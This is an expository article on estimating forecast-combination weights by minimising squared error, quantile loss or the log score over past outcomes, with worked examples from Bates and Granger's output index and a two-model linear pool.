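# Estimating the weights of a forecast combination by minimising a scoring rule over a past sample

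## The estimation problem: forecasts, outcomes, a combination formula and a loss

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. It is common in economics, energy, retail and epidemiology. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace it back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Galton's average weights every guess equally. If the forecasters have a track record, we can instead find the weights that would have produced the smallest total loss on past outcomes and use them for future forecasts. Combination then becomes a statistical estimation problem in which the weights are the unknown parameters.

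### Two trends and sixteen years

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked through a small example in 1969, which Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, reports with recalculated figures. The quantity is an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector, which rose from 58 in 1948 to 145 in 1965. One forecast for each year extends a straight-line trend through the index up to the year before. The other extends an exponential trend through the same data. An error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative number means that the forecast was too high. Here are six of the sixteen years, with the totals for all of them:

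| Year | Output | Linear trend, error | Exponential trend, error | Weights 0.16 and 0.84, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 77 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −3.11 |
| 1957 | 96 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.08 |
| 1959 | 103 | −1.3 | −4.8 | −4.28 |
| 1961 | 116 | 3.2 | −1.4 | −0.71 |
| 1963 | 133 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 3.74 |
| 1965 | 145 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Sum of squared errors, 1950–65 | | 263.3 | 84.4 | 78.8 |

The exponential trend is clearly the better of the two forecasts, but giving the linear trend a weight of 0.16 reduces the sum of squared errors from 84.4, for the exponential trend alone, to 78.8. Equal weights would have raised it to about 110. The sum is rather flat near its minimum, staying below 80 for any weight on the linear trend between 0.10 and 0.20. Nobody could have known the 0.16 in 1950, since the calculation uses all sixteen years.

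In 1963, Barnard averaged two forecasts of airline traffic with equal weights. Bates and Granger then used past performance to set the weights. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), a reprint of the 1969 paper, they argue that the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use variables that the other forecast omits, or it may assume a different form for the relationship. The two trends differ only in form, since both use only the index's own past. Bates and Granger warn that in this situation a combination need not beat the better forecast.

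### The estimator

The component forecasts f₁ₜ, …, fₖₜ are the k forecasts that go into the combination. They come from models or people and are published at time t, before the outcome yₜ₊₁ is known. This order matters because weights chosen using values that depend on the outcome would rest partly on hindsight. For example, a trend fitted to all the data up to 1965 uses the outcome for 1960, so its value for 1960 is not a forecast.

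A combination formula is a rule, with unknown parameters w, that turns the component forecasts into one forecast, C(f₁ₜ, …, fₖₜ; w). The term comes from Gneiting and Ranjan, in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). For single numbers the usual formula is the weighted average w₁f₁ₜ + … + wₖfₖₜ. If the components are whole probability distributions, the counterpart is the linear pool:

F = w₁F₁ + … + wₖFₖ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

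F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, credit the pool to Stone (1961). Stone considered a group whose members agree on what they want but disagree on the probabilities, so they take a weighted average of their probability densities and act on the result. He took the weights as given and did not consider a record of outcomes.

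Pooling two distributions differs from averaging their centres. If one forecaster expects about 100 and another about 120, both with little uncertainty, an equal-weight pool has a peak near each value and almost no probability near 110.

The parameters can include more than weights. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) considers both a linear pool of two sources and the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled probability through a curve with two parameters. Training data determine the weight and both curve parameters. When both curve parameters equal one, the curve is a straight line and the formula reduces to the linear pool.

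The last ingredient is a loss L, a number that says how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known. The estimated parameters are then

ŵ = argmin over w of Σ L( C(f₁ₜ, …, fₖₜ; w), yₜ₊₁ ), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T

The estimate is the candidate w whose combined forecasts would have had the smallest total loss over all the past dates. Frazier and colleagues write the estimator in this form for both point forecasts and distributions, changing only the loss L.

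When L is a loss on distributions, Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call ŵ the optimum score estimator. Their paper covers fitting statistical models in general, which includes estimating combination weights. They advise choosing a loss suited to the problem and optimising its average over the sample. The approach is also known as "minimum contrast estimation" in an older literature that they cite, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it "minimum scoring rule inference". Maximum likelihood is the special case in which L is the log score.

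Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a simple justification for this method when outcomes fall into a finite number of categories. If the next outcome follows the distribution of the past ones, the fitted parameters give the lowest expected loss that the formula can reach. That assumption is doubtful in the output example, where the linear trend starts to miss badly from about 1961. What ŵ converges to as the record grows is a separate question, and it is harder than it looks because usually no choice of weights makes the formula exactly right.

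### Point losses and what they elicit

A point loss compares a single-number forecast x with the outcome y. The loss elicits the mean if the x that minimises the expected loss is always the mean of the outcome's distribution, and likewise for other features of the distribution. Three point losses cover most of the literature on weights.

- Squared error, (x − y)², elicits the mean. Its expected value is (x − E[Y])² plus the variance of Y, and x affects only the first term.
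- Absolute error, |x − y|, elicits the median.
- Quantile loss at level α, (1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y), elicits the α-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. The symbol 1{x ≥ y} stands for 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise.

As x increases, the quantile loss rises at rate 1 − α if the outcome lies below x and falls at rate α if the outcome lies above. For a continuous distribution, these two effects balance on average where the probability of an outcome below x is α, so the α-quantile minimises the expected loss. At α = ½ the quantile loss is half the absolute error, which is why absolute error elicits the median.

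*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of loss can change which forecaster ranks best. Its example is a simulated asset value that is never negative and very volatile. A statistician knows the process and forecasts its true mean every day, while an optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Across 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician.

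The pessimist has no skill. But the distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and absolute error penalises the statistician for reporting the mean instead of the median. Fitting weights to these forecasts by absolute error would therefore give the pessimist a good deal of weight, because that moves the combination down towards the median. The resulting combination is fine for a user who wants the median but wrong for one who wants the mean, even though the weights correctly minimise the chosen loss.

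### Scoring rules and strict propriety

A scoring rule S(P, y) assigns a loss to a whole predictive distribution P once the outcome y is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution Q cannot lower her expected loss by reporting something else. It is strictly proper if, in addition, Q is the only report that reaches the minimum:

E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)] when Y follows Q, with equality only if P = Q

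Waghmare and Ziegel give the three standard examples in this form:

- The Brier score, for an event that happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of the event.
- The log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the density or probability that the forecast gave to the outcome.
- The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast.

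A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of about 0.36. The integrand of the CRPS at each threshold x is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at or below x", and the integral adds these scores up over all thresholds. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it has the same unit as the outcome. It also rewards probability close to the outcome, whereas the log score depends only on the density at the outcome. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, and so is the CRPS among distributions with a finite mean.

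Two lines of algebra show why the square in the Brier score is needed. Suppose the event has probability q and the forecast is p. The expected losses are

Brier score: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Absolute error: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The first has its only minimum at p = q. The second is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 1 if q is above one half and at p = 0 if q is below. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.30. The minimum is again at the median, because the median of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is itself 0 or 1 (unless q is exactly one half).

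An improper score also distorts the estimated weights. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.6 and another always says 0.8, about events that happen 70% of the time. Minimising the Brier score gives each forecaster half the weight, so the combined forecast is 0.7, whereas minimising the absolute error gives the second forecaster all the weight, so the combined forecast is 0.8.

Gneiting and Raftery found the same failure in real data, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a standard deviation of r times the spread of the runs, where r was to be estimated. The typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread, so r should be above one. The estimate was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, and two other strictly proper rules gave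 values in between. They also scored the forecasts by the density at the outcome without the logarithm, which is not a proper rule. The estimate fell to 0.05, which implies almost no uncertainty in the forecasts.

The choice among strictly proper scoring rules still matters, as the difference between 1.62 and 2.41 illustrates. Strict propriety excludes absurd answers, but the rules can still give different answers when the sample is finite and the combination formula is imperfect.

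Sign conventions for scores differ between papers and are easy to confuse. Gneiting and Raftery, and also Forbes, write scores as rewards to maximise, so their log score is log p(y). Waghmare and Ziegel note that most of the newer literature uses losses. Reversing the sign and minimising instead of maximising does not change the estimates.

### Which weights to allow

Most methods search only over weights that are non-negative and sum to one. There is a strong reason to do this when the forecasts are distributions, because weights that sum to one keep the total probability at one and non-negative weights guarantee that no outcome gets a negative probability.

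Point forecasts can be combined without these constraints, but the constraints keep the combination between its lowest and highest component. If every component is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, then weights that sum to one also make the combination unbiased. Clements points out that this assumes a regression of the outcomes on each forecast has intercept zero and slope one. When that fails, a user can add an intercept to the formula, or go further and let the weights sum to something other than one, as Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984.

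For the output index, the exponential trend forecast too high on average and the linear trend too low, so part of the gain from combining them came from their biases cancelling. If each forecast is first corrected by the average of its own past errors, the exponential trend alone has a sum of squared errors of 77.0, below the 78.8 of the original combination, and any positive weight on the linear trend increases the sum. The best weights that sum to one are then −0.22 on the linear trend and 1.22 on the exponential, with a sum of squared errors of 72.6. An estimator restricted to non-negative weights would instead return 0 and 1, dropping the linear trend. It is hard to say which weights are better for 1966, because sixteen observations are weak evidence for a negative weight.

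### Two meanings of "consistent"

The original papers use "consistent" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. In statistics, an estimator ŵ is consistent if it converges to the true parameter value as the sample grows, which is how *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) defines the term. In forecast evaluation, a loss is consistent for the mean, for example, if reporting the mean minimises the expected loss, and strictly consistent if only the mean does. Gneiting credits this usage to Murphy and Daan in 1985. Saying that a loss "elicits" a feature, and keeping "consistent" for estimators, avoids the ambiguity.

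The two properties are closely connected. According to *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025), an estimator that minimises a sum of losses converges to the true parameter, under general conditions, if and only if the loss is strictly consistent for the feature that the parameter describes. *Characterizing M-estimators* (2022) gives a formal argument for this link, with the corollary that consistent estimation of this kind is essentially impossible for a feature that no loss elicits. The variance is such a feature, as is expected shortfall, a measure of the average outcome in the worst cases. Frazier and colleagues note that this problem can be avoided by forecasting the feature together with a second one. The variance is paired with the mean, and expected shortfall with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin.

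## Weights for point forecasts: squared error, quantile loss and asymmetric losses

Under squared error, the best weights for point forecasts have an exact formula. It depends only on how large the component forecasts' errors are and how strongly they are correlated. Other losses usually need a numerical search, but they often give the same weights with a different intercept.

### Two unbiased forecasts

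Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors e₁ and e₂ have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. With weight w on forecast 1 and 1 − w on forecast 2, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. It averages zero, so its mean squared error equals its variance:

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

The derivative with respect to w is zero at

w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

This is the Bates–Granger weight. Its denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless the forecasts are identical.

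Suppose σ₁² = 1, σ₂² = 2 and σ₁₂ = 0.5. Then w* = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the mean squared error is 0.875, compared with 1.0 for either equal weights or forecast 1 alone. The less accurate forecast gets a quarter of the weight because much of its error is unrelated to the error of forecast 1, and averaging cancels some of it. Here V(w) = 0.875 + 2(w − 0.75)², so any weight between 0.5 and 1 beats both alternatives. This range is useful because in practice the variances and covariance are estimates, and their sampling error carries over to the weights.

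### Many forecasts

Newbold and Granger extended the formula to more than two forecasts in 1974. Let Σ be the matrix of error variances and covariances, and let **1** be a column of ones. Minimising w′Σw over weights that sum to one gives

w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**), with mean squared error 1 / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

At this minimum, every component's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one component had a lower covariance than another, moving a little weight towards it would reduce the loss. In the example above both covariances are 0.875.

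Adding a third forecast with variance 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and lowers the mean squared error to 0.8. Because every covariance is 0.5, each forecast's error behaves like a shared error of variance 0.5 plus an independent part. The weights sum to one, so the combination keeps the whole shared error, and adding more forecasts of this kind cannot bring the mean squared error below 0.5.

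Twenty forecasts have 20 variances and 190 covariances, which is a lot to estimate from a short record. Bates and Granger therefore also suggested ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. In the two-forecast example this gives forecast 1 a weight of 0.67 and a mean squared error of 0.889, very close to the optimum. Wang and colleagues cite two large comparisons, from 1974 and 1983, in which weights that ignored the covariances did better than weights that used estimates of them.

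### The same weights from a regression

For two forecasts with weights that sum to one, the total squared error over the past sample is

Σ [ (y − f₂) − w(f₁ − f₂) ]²

Minimising this is a least-squares regression of y − f₂ on f₁ − f₂ without an intercept. The slope is the Bates–Granger weight, with sample averages of e₁², e₂² and e₁e₂ in place of the variances and covariance. Granger and Ramanathan built on this link in 1984 and compared three regressions of the outcome on the forecasts:

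- weights that sum to one, without an intercept, which reproduces the Bates–Granger weights;
- free weights, without an intercept;
- free weights, with an intercept.

Each regression contains the one above it as a special case, so the fit to the past sample can only improve down the list. That says nothing about future forecasts. The important difference is what each regression does about biased components. To see it in isolation, take a single forecast that is perfect except that it is always 2 too high, and an outcome with variance 4:

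| Regression | Fit if the outcome averages 10 | Mean squared error | Fit if the outcome averages 0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one, no intercept | weight 1 | 4 | weight 1 | 4 |
| Free weights, no intercept | weight 0.84 | 0.11 | weight 0.5 | 2 |
| Free weights, intercept | weight 1, intercept −2 | 0 | weight 1, intercept −2 | 0 |

With a single component, forcing the weights to sum to one leaves the whole bias in place. With several, this regression can still reduce bias by offsetting one component's bias with another's, as it did with the two trends for the output index. An intercept removes a constant bias exactly, but free weights without an intercept can only rescale the forecasts. If a forecast is usually near 12 and runs 2 too high, cutting it by 16% removes nearly the right amount. Rescaling works poorly when the outcome averages zero, as many growth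 rates and returns roughly do.

Granger and Ramanathan recommended the regression with an intercept and free weights whether or not the components are biased. There is a catch, though, which Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, trace to Diebold (1988). Leaving the intercept aside, the forecast minus the outcome is

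(Σwᵢ − 1)y + Σwᵢ(fᵢ − y)

If the weights sum to 0.9, the combination's error includes a tenth of the outcome. When the outcome rises from 100 to 150 and every component forecast rises by the same 50, the combination rises by only 45. For a trending series, it is safer to keep the intercept and make the weights sum to one, which removes constant bias without making the error depend on the outcome's level.

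### Negative weights

If the covariance in the two-forecast example rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the formula gives w* = 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, so the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The mean squared error is 0.933, against 1.0 for forecast 1 alone and 1.35 for equal weights. Inverse-error weights, which ignore the covariance, now also do worse than forecast 1 alone, with a mean squared error of 1.2.

Forecast 2 gets a negative weight because it tends to miss in the same direction as forecast 1, and by more. With these numbers, e₂ equals 1.2e₁ plus an unrelated error. If forecast 1 is 100 and forecast 2 is 103, the gap suggests that both are too high. The combination is 99, whereas weights between zero and one would give a value between 100 and 103.

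Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study when a forecast gets a negative weight. With two forecasts, the less accurate one does when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. Here the correlation is 0.85 and the ratio is 0.71. If forecast 2 were forecast 1 plus independent noise, the correlation would equal the ratio and forecast 2 would get zero weight. The linear trend, which earlier got a weight of −0.22 after both trends were corrected for bias, also meets the condition for a negative weight.

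A non-negativity constraint would return 1 and 0 in this example, raising the mean squared error from 0.933 to 1.0. What it buys is stability. The denominator of the formula has shrunk from 2 to 0.6, so small errors in the estimated covariance now move the weight a long way:

| Estimated covariance (true value 1.2) | Weight on forecast 1 | True mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
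| 1.2 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| 1.3 | 1.75 | 1.04 |

An overestimate of 0.1 is enough to make the unconstrained weights worse than the constrained ones. In the original example, with a true covariance of 0.5, the same overestimate moves the weight only from 0.75 to 0.78. Radchenko and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that negative weights arise mainly among highly correlated forecasts and that estimates of those weights are unstable when the variances are also similar.

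The constraint can also be interpreted as a correction to the covariance matrix. Zou and colleagues use a portfolio theory result from Jagannathan and Ma (2003) to show that the constrained weights are what the unconstrained formula would give after lowering some variances and covariances. In the example, lowering the covariance from 1.2 to 1.0 and the variance of forecast 2 from 2 to 1.6 gives weights of exactly 1 and 0. So imposing the constraint amounts to relying less on a very high estimated covariance, which is often sensible in a small sample.

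Empirical evidence mostly favours limiting negative weights. Wang and colleagues describe comparisons from 1992 in which non-negative regression weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than the other regression weights. But zero need not be the best limit. Using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues found that allowing slightly negative weights could reduce the loss by more than 10% relative to a limit at zero. The limit must then be chosen using the same short record as the weights.

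### What theory says about the constraints

Zou and colleagues compare five sets of allowed weights: unrestricted weights, weights that sum to one, weights that each lie between zero and one, weights that satisfy both conditions, and weights whose squares sum to one. For their main results on bias and variance they treat the component forecasts as fixed and assume that the mean of the outcome is a constant plus some weighted sum of them. For the regression weights they derive the following:

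- If the constant is not zero, only the regression with an intercept gives an unbiased combination.
- If the constant is zero, a tighter constraint gives a bias at least as large as a looser one.
- Variance runs the other way. It is highest with an intercept and free weights, lower without the intercept, and lower again when the weights must sum to one.
- The solution is unique under the first four sets if no component is an exact linear combination of the others.
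- Exact zeros arise only under the sets that rule out negative weights. These constraints can therefore select components as well as weight them.

The variance ordering is exact, but the bias ordering relies on the approximation that the average constrained estimate is the allowed point nearest to the true weights. This approximation fails at the edge of the allowed set. If a component's true weight is zero, a non-negative estimate can only err upwards, so its average is above zero.

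For constraints without a closed-form solution, Zou and colleagues give only upper bounds on the variance and the mean squared error. These bounds are smaller for tighter constraints, but a smaller bound does not imply a smaller error, and the bounds are very loose. For two forecasts near 100 and an outcome with mean 100, the bound under non-negative weights that sum to one is about 80,000. For comparison, the exponential trend's average squared error on the output index was about 5.

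The theory therefore establishes a trade-off between bias and variance but does not identify the best constraint for a given sample. To choose one, Zou and colleagues propose computing prediction intervals under each constraint and comparing their lengths. They compute the intervals by conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data.

### Absolute error and quantile loss

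Changing the loss changes how much each past date counts. For two forecasts with weights that sum to one, every date t has a weight

rₜ = e₂ₜ / (e₂ₜ − e₁ₜ)

at which the combination would have been exactly right. The least-squares weight is the average of these rₜ, with each date counted in proportion to the squared gap between the forecasts. The weight that minimises total absolute error is their median, with each date counted in proportion to the gap itself.

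For the six years of the output index tabulated earlier, squared error gives the linear trend a weight of 0.12. Absolute error gives it zero, because the weighted median falls on 1965, when the exponential trend was exactly right. Six years are far too few to choose between these weights, but in general a year with an extreme outcome can move an average a long way while barely moving a median. Wang and colleagues note that Nowotarski and colleagues (2014) fitted free weights with absolute loss, which is more robust to outliers.

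Minimising quantile loss at level α amounts to quantile regression, which models the α-quantile of the outcome as a linear function of the component forecasts. The weights have no closed formula, but standard software can find them quickly by solving a linear programme. If the combination includes an intercept, a share α of the past outcomes lies below the fitted values, give or take the few that lie exactly on them.

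### When an asymmetric loss changes only the intercept

Quantile loss with α different from ½ is the simplest asymmetric loss. Grolmusz (2023), in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, gives the example of a firm forecasting its sales. A forecast that is too high leaves the firm with inventory to store, while one that is too low costs it sales and perhaps its reputation. There is no reason for the two costs to be equal. Besides quantile loss, the usual choices are:

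- Asymmetric quadratic loss, which multiplies the squared error by α if the outcome exceeds the forecast and by 1 − α otherwise.
- Linex loss, exp(a(y − x)) − a(y − x) − 1, where x is the forecast. With a > 0 it rises roughly exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high.

Elliott and Timmermann (2004), in *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*, give conditions under which replacing squared error with another loss changes only the intercept, not the weights. The loss must depend on the forecast and outcome only through the error, and the outcome and the component forecasts must jointly follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal or multivariate t. In this family, every weighted sum of the variables has the same shape up to its centre and spread.

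If the forecast errors have an elliptical distribution, the combined error can be written as m + sZ, where m is its mean, s is its spread, and Z has the same distribution whatever the weights. The expected loss therefore depends on the weights only through m and s. The intercept can set m to any value without affecting s, so the weights matter only through s. Increasing s while holding m fixed spreads the errors out around the same mean, which cannot reduce the expected value of a convex loss. The weights that minimise s are therefore optimal for any convex loss, and these are the squared-error weights, so the asymmetry of the loss affects only the intercept.

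In the first example, the errors are normal, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined error variance is 0.875. Quantile loss at α = 0.9 penalises each unit of error nine times as heavily when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. Under this loss, the best combination adds 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.20, to the weighted average. Under linex loss with a = 1, it adds half the variance, or 0.44. The weights remain 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases.

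Omitting the intercept is a serious mistake here because, with unbiased components and weights that sum to one, it fixes the combination's mean error, m, at zero. Minimising quantile loss at 0.9 still gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the outcome then exceeds the combined forecast half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

The same reasoning applies to absolute and squared error. For a normal error with mean zero, the expected absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, so the same weights minimise both losses. Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, argue that this equivalence extends to a wide class of symmetric and asymmetric error distributions, provided the weights sum to one. In their example with two skewed errors, both losses give one forecast a weight of 0.23. If the weights must sum to 0.5 instead, the combination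 is biased, and the two losses trade bias against variance differently, so that forecast's weight is 0.16 under absolute error and 0.11 under squared error.

The equivalence does not hold for every pair of distributions, even symmetric ones. Suppose one forecast always misses by 1, while the other is exactly right three times in four and otherwise misses by 2. The errors are independent, and misses are equally likely in either direction. Both error variances equal 1, so minimising expected squared error gives equal weights. Minimising expected absolute error puts all the weight on the second forecast, for an expected loss of 0.5 against 0.625 with equal weights. The two criteria differ because the weights change the shape of the combined error's distribution as well as its variance.

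### When the weights change too

When errors are skewed, an asymmetric loss can give very different weights from squared error. Suppose forecast 1 is usually a third of a unit too high, but one time in ten it is 3 units too low. Forecast 2 is usually a third of a unit too low, but one time in ten it is 3 units too high. The two errors are independent, each with mean zero and variance one, so squared error again gives equal weights.

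Under quantile loss at level 0.9, the best combination gives forecast 2 all the weight and has an intercept of a third of a unit. The outcome then never exceeds the combined forecast, and the expected loss is 0.033, against 0.15 for equal weights. At level 0.1, forecast 1 gets all the weight. Elliott and Timmermann show more generally that the optimal weights can depend strongly on the asymmetry of the loss and the skewness of the errors, and that in such cases estimated weights can outperform equal weights, which usually have the advantage.

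This matters only when real forecast errors are skewed enough, and how often they are is an empirical question. Van Eijk (2025), in *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, combined analysts' forecasts of company revenues and found skewness and fat tails in a few of the combined errors. He replaced normal errors with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose likelihood corresponds to quantile loss, and estimated the degree of asymmetry from the data. The new model was better at predicting whether revenue would be above or below the analysts' average. But it also forecasts the mode instead of the mean, so the improvement may not come from the weights.

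## Weights for predictive distributions fitted with the log score

Economists published combined distributions long before anyone estimated the weights. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has averaged its members' distributions for output and inflation since 1968, always with equal weights. Hall and Mitchell (2007), in *Combining density forecasts*, proposed choosing the weights of a linear pool to minimise its average log score over past outcomes. The resulting weights are maximum likelihood estimates of the proportions in a mixture with known components.

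### Why the log score

Suppose the outcome Y has true density p and the forecast density is f. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of f from p is

KL(p, f) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / f(y) ) dy = E[log p(Y)] − E[log f(Y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if f and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is the amount by which the expected log score rises when a forecaster reports f instead of p.

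Nobody knows p, even after the event, so nobody can compute the divergence itself. But the term E[log p(Y)] doesn't involve the weights. The other term, −E[log f(Y)], is the expected log score of the forecast, and an average over past outcomes estimates it. The weights that minimise the estimated divergence of the pool are therefore

ŵ = argmin over w of (1/T) Σₜ −log( w₁f₁(yₜ) + … + wₖfₖ(yₜ) )

where fⱼ(yₜ) is the density that component j gave to the outcome at date t. These numbers are all that the calculation needs.

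Hall and Mitchell started with a different criterion. In a first version, *“Optimal” combination of density forecasts* (2004), they calculated the probability that the pool gave to values at or below each outcome. These probabilities have a uniform distribution if the forecasts are right, so Hall and Mitchell chose the weights that minimised a statistic for testing uniformity. They combined 42 forecasts of UK inflation each from the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research with a crude benchmark centred on inflation five quarters earlier. The benchmark got a weight of 0.73, the Bank 0.27 and the Institute zero.

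A test of uniformity is a poor substitute for a scoring rule. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of inflation every quarter will pass the test without knowing anything about the coming year. The log score would give her a worse score than a better-informed forecaster, who puts more density near the outcome. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009; journal version 2011) reports that the 2007 paper also showed that optimising the log score directly was more reliable than some methods based on these probabilities.

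### An example with ten outcomes

Models A and B have each issued ten predictive distributions. These are the densities they gave to the outcomes:

| | Density from A | Density from B | Density from a pool with weight w on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3w |
| Four outcomes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.2w |

The average log score of the pool is

L(w) = −0.6 log(0.1 + 0.3w) − 0.4 log(0.3 − 0.2w)

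Its derivative is zero at w = 0.767. The average loss there is 1.433, compared with 1.471 for A alone, 1.863 for B alone and 1.476 for equal weights.

Only differences in loss are meaningful, because E[log p(Y)] is unknown and the pool's loss of 1.433 therefore can't be converted into a distance from the truth. The pool's loss is 0.038 lower than A's, so the geometric mean of its density at the outcomes is about 4% higher. This slightly overstates the pool's advantage, since the weight was fitted to the same ten outcomes.

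### Convexity and the conditions at the minimum

The pooled density at each outcome is linear in the weights, and minus the logarithm is a convex function, so the average loss is convex in the weights. Any local minimum is then a global one, and a search cannot get stuck in the wrong place. For two components the second derivative is the average of

( (fₐ(yₜ) − f_b(yₜ)) / pooled density )²

which is positive unless A and B gave the same density to every outcome. In the example it is 1.24 at the minimum. Moving the weight by 0.1 in either direction therefore costs only about 0.006.

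To recognise the minimum with any number of components, compute for each component j the average ratio of its density to the pooled density:

rⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ fⱼ(yₜ) / Σₖ wₖfₖ(yₜ)

If we shrink all the weights by a small fraction ε and give the freed weight to component j, the average loss changes by about −ε(rⱼ − 1). The weights are therefore optimal when

- rⱼ = 1 for every component with positive weight, and
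- rⱼ ≤ 1 for every component with zero weight.

At w = 0.767, the pooled density is 0.33 for the six outcomes and 0.147 for the other four. The average ratio of A's density to the pooled density is 0.6 × 0.4/0.33 + 0.4 × 0.1/0.147 = 1, and the average for B is also 1.

The condition for zero weight gives a quick test of whether one model should get all the weight. With all the weight on A, the average ratio of B's density to A's is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.35. This is above one, so B should get some weight.

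### Computing the weights

General-purpose software for convex problems can find the weights, but there is a simpler method. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, derive this update:

wⱼ ← (1/T) Σₜ wⱼfⱼ(yₜ) / Σₖ wₖfₖ(yₜ)

The term inside the sum is the share of the pooled density at date t that comes from component j. The new weight is the average of these shares, which equals the old weight multiplied by rⱼ. This update is the expectation–maximisation algorithm for mixture proportions.

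With equal starting weights in the example, A supplies 0.2 of the pooled density of 0.25, or 80%, for each of the six outcomes. For each of the other four, it supplies 0.05 of 0.2, or 25%. A's new weight is its average share, 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58.

| Updates | Weight on A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.4756 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 1.4539 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 1.4436 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 1.4386 |
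| 5 | 0.714 | 1.4347 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 1.4331 |
| Minimum | 0.767 | 1.4330 |

The weights stay non-negative and sum to one without any extra work, because they are averages of shares. The update also never increases the loss, for the following reason. Let bⱼₜ be component j's share at date t under the current weights aⱼ. Changing the weights to wⱼ multiplies the pooled density at date t by Σⱼ bⱼₜ(wⱼ/aⱼ). The logarithm is concave, so the log of this average is at least Σⱼ bⱼₜ log(wⱼ/aⱼ). Averaging over dates shows that the loss falls by at least

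Σⱼ b̄ⱼ log(wⱼ/aⱼ), where b̄ⱼ is component j's average share

This guaranteed improvement is largest when the new weights are wⱼ = b̄ⱼ, which is the update. It then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old weights to the new ones, so it is positive until the weights stop changing. In the first step of the example, the guaranteed improvement is 0.013 and the loss falls by 0.022.

Conflitti and colleagues do not fully analyse convergence. In practice the method is reliable but can be slow near the minimum, where each update in the example removes only about 22% of the remaining error in the weight. Every starting weight should be positive, since a weight that starts at zero stays there. The largest rⱼ gives a stopping rule, because convexity implies that the current loss exceeds the minimum by at most max rⱼ − 1. After ten updates in the example, this bound is 0.004, while the true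 excess is about 0.0001.

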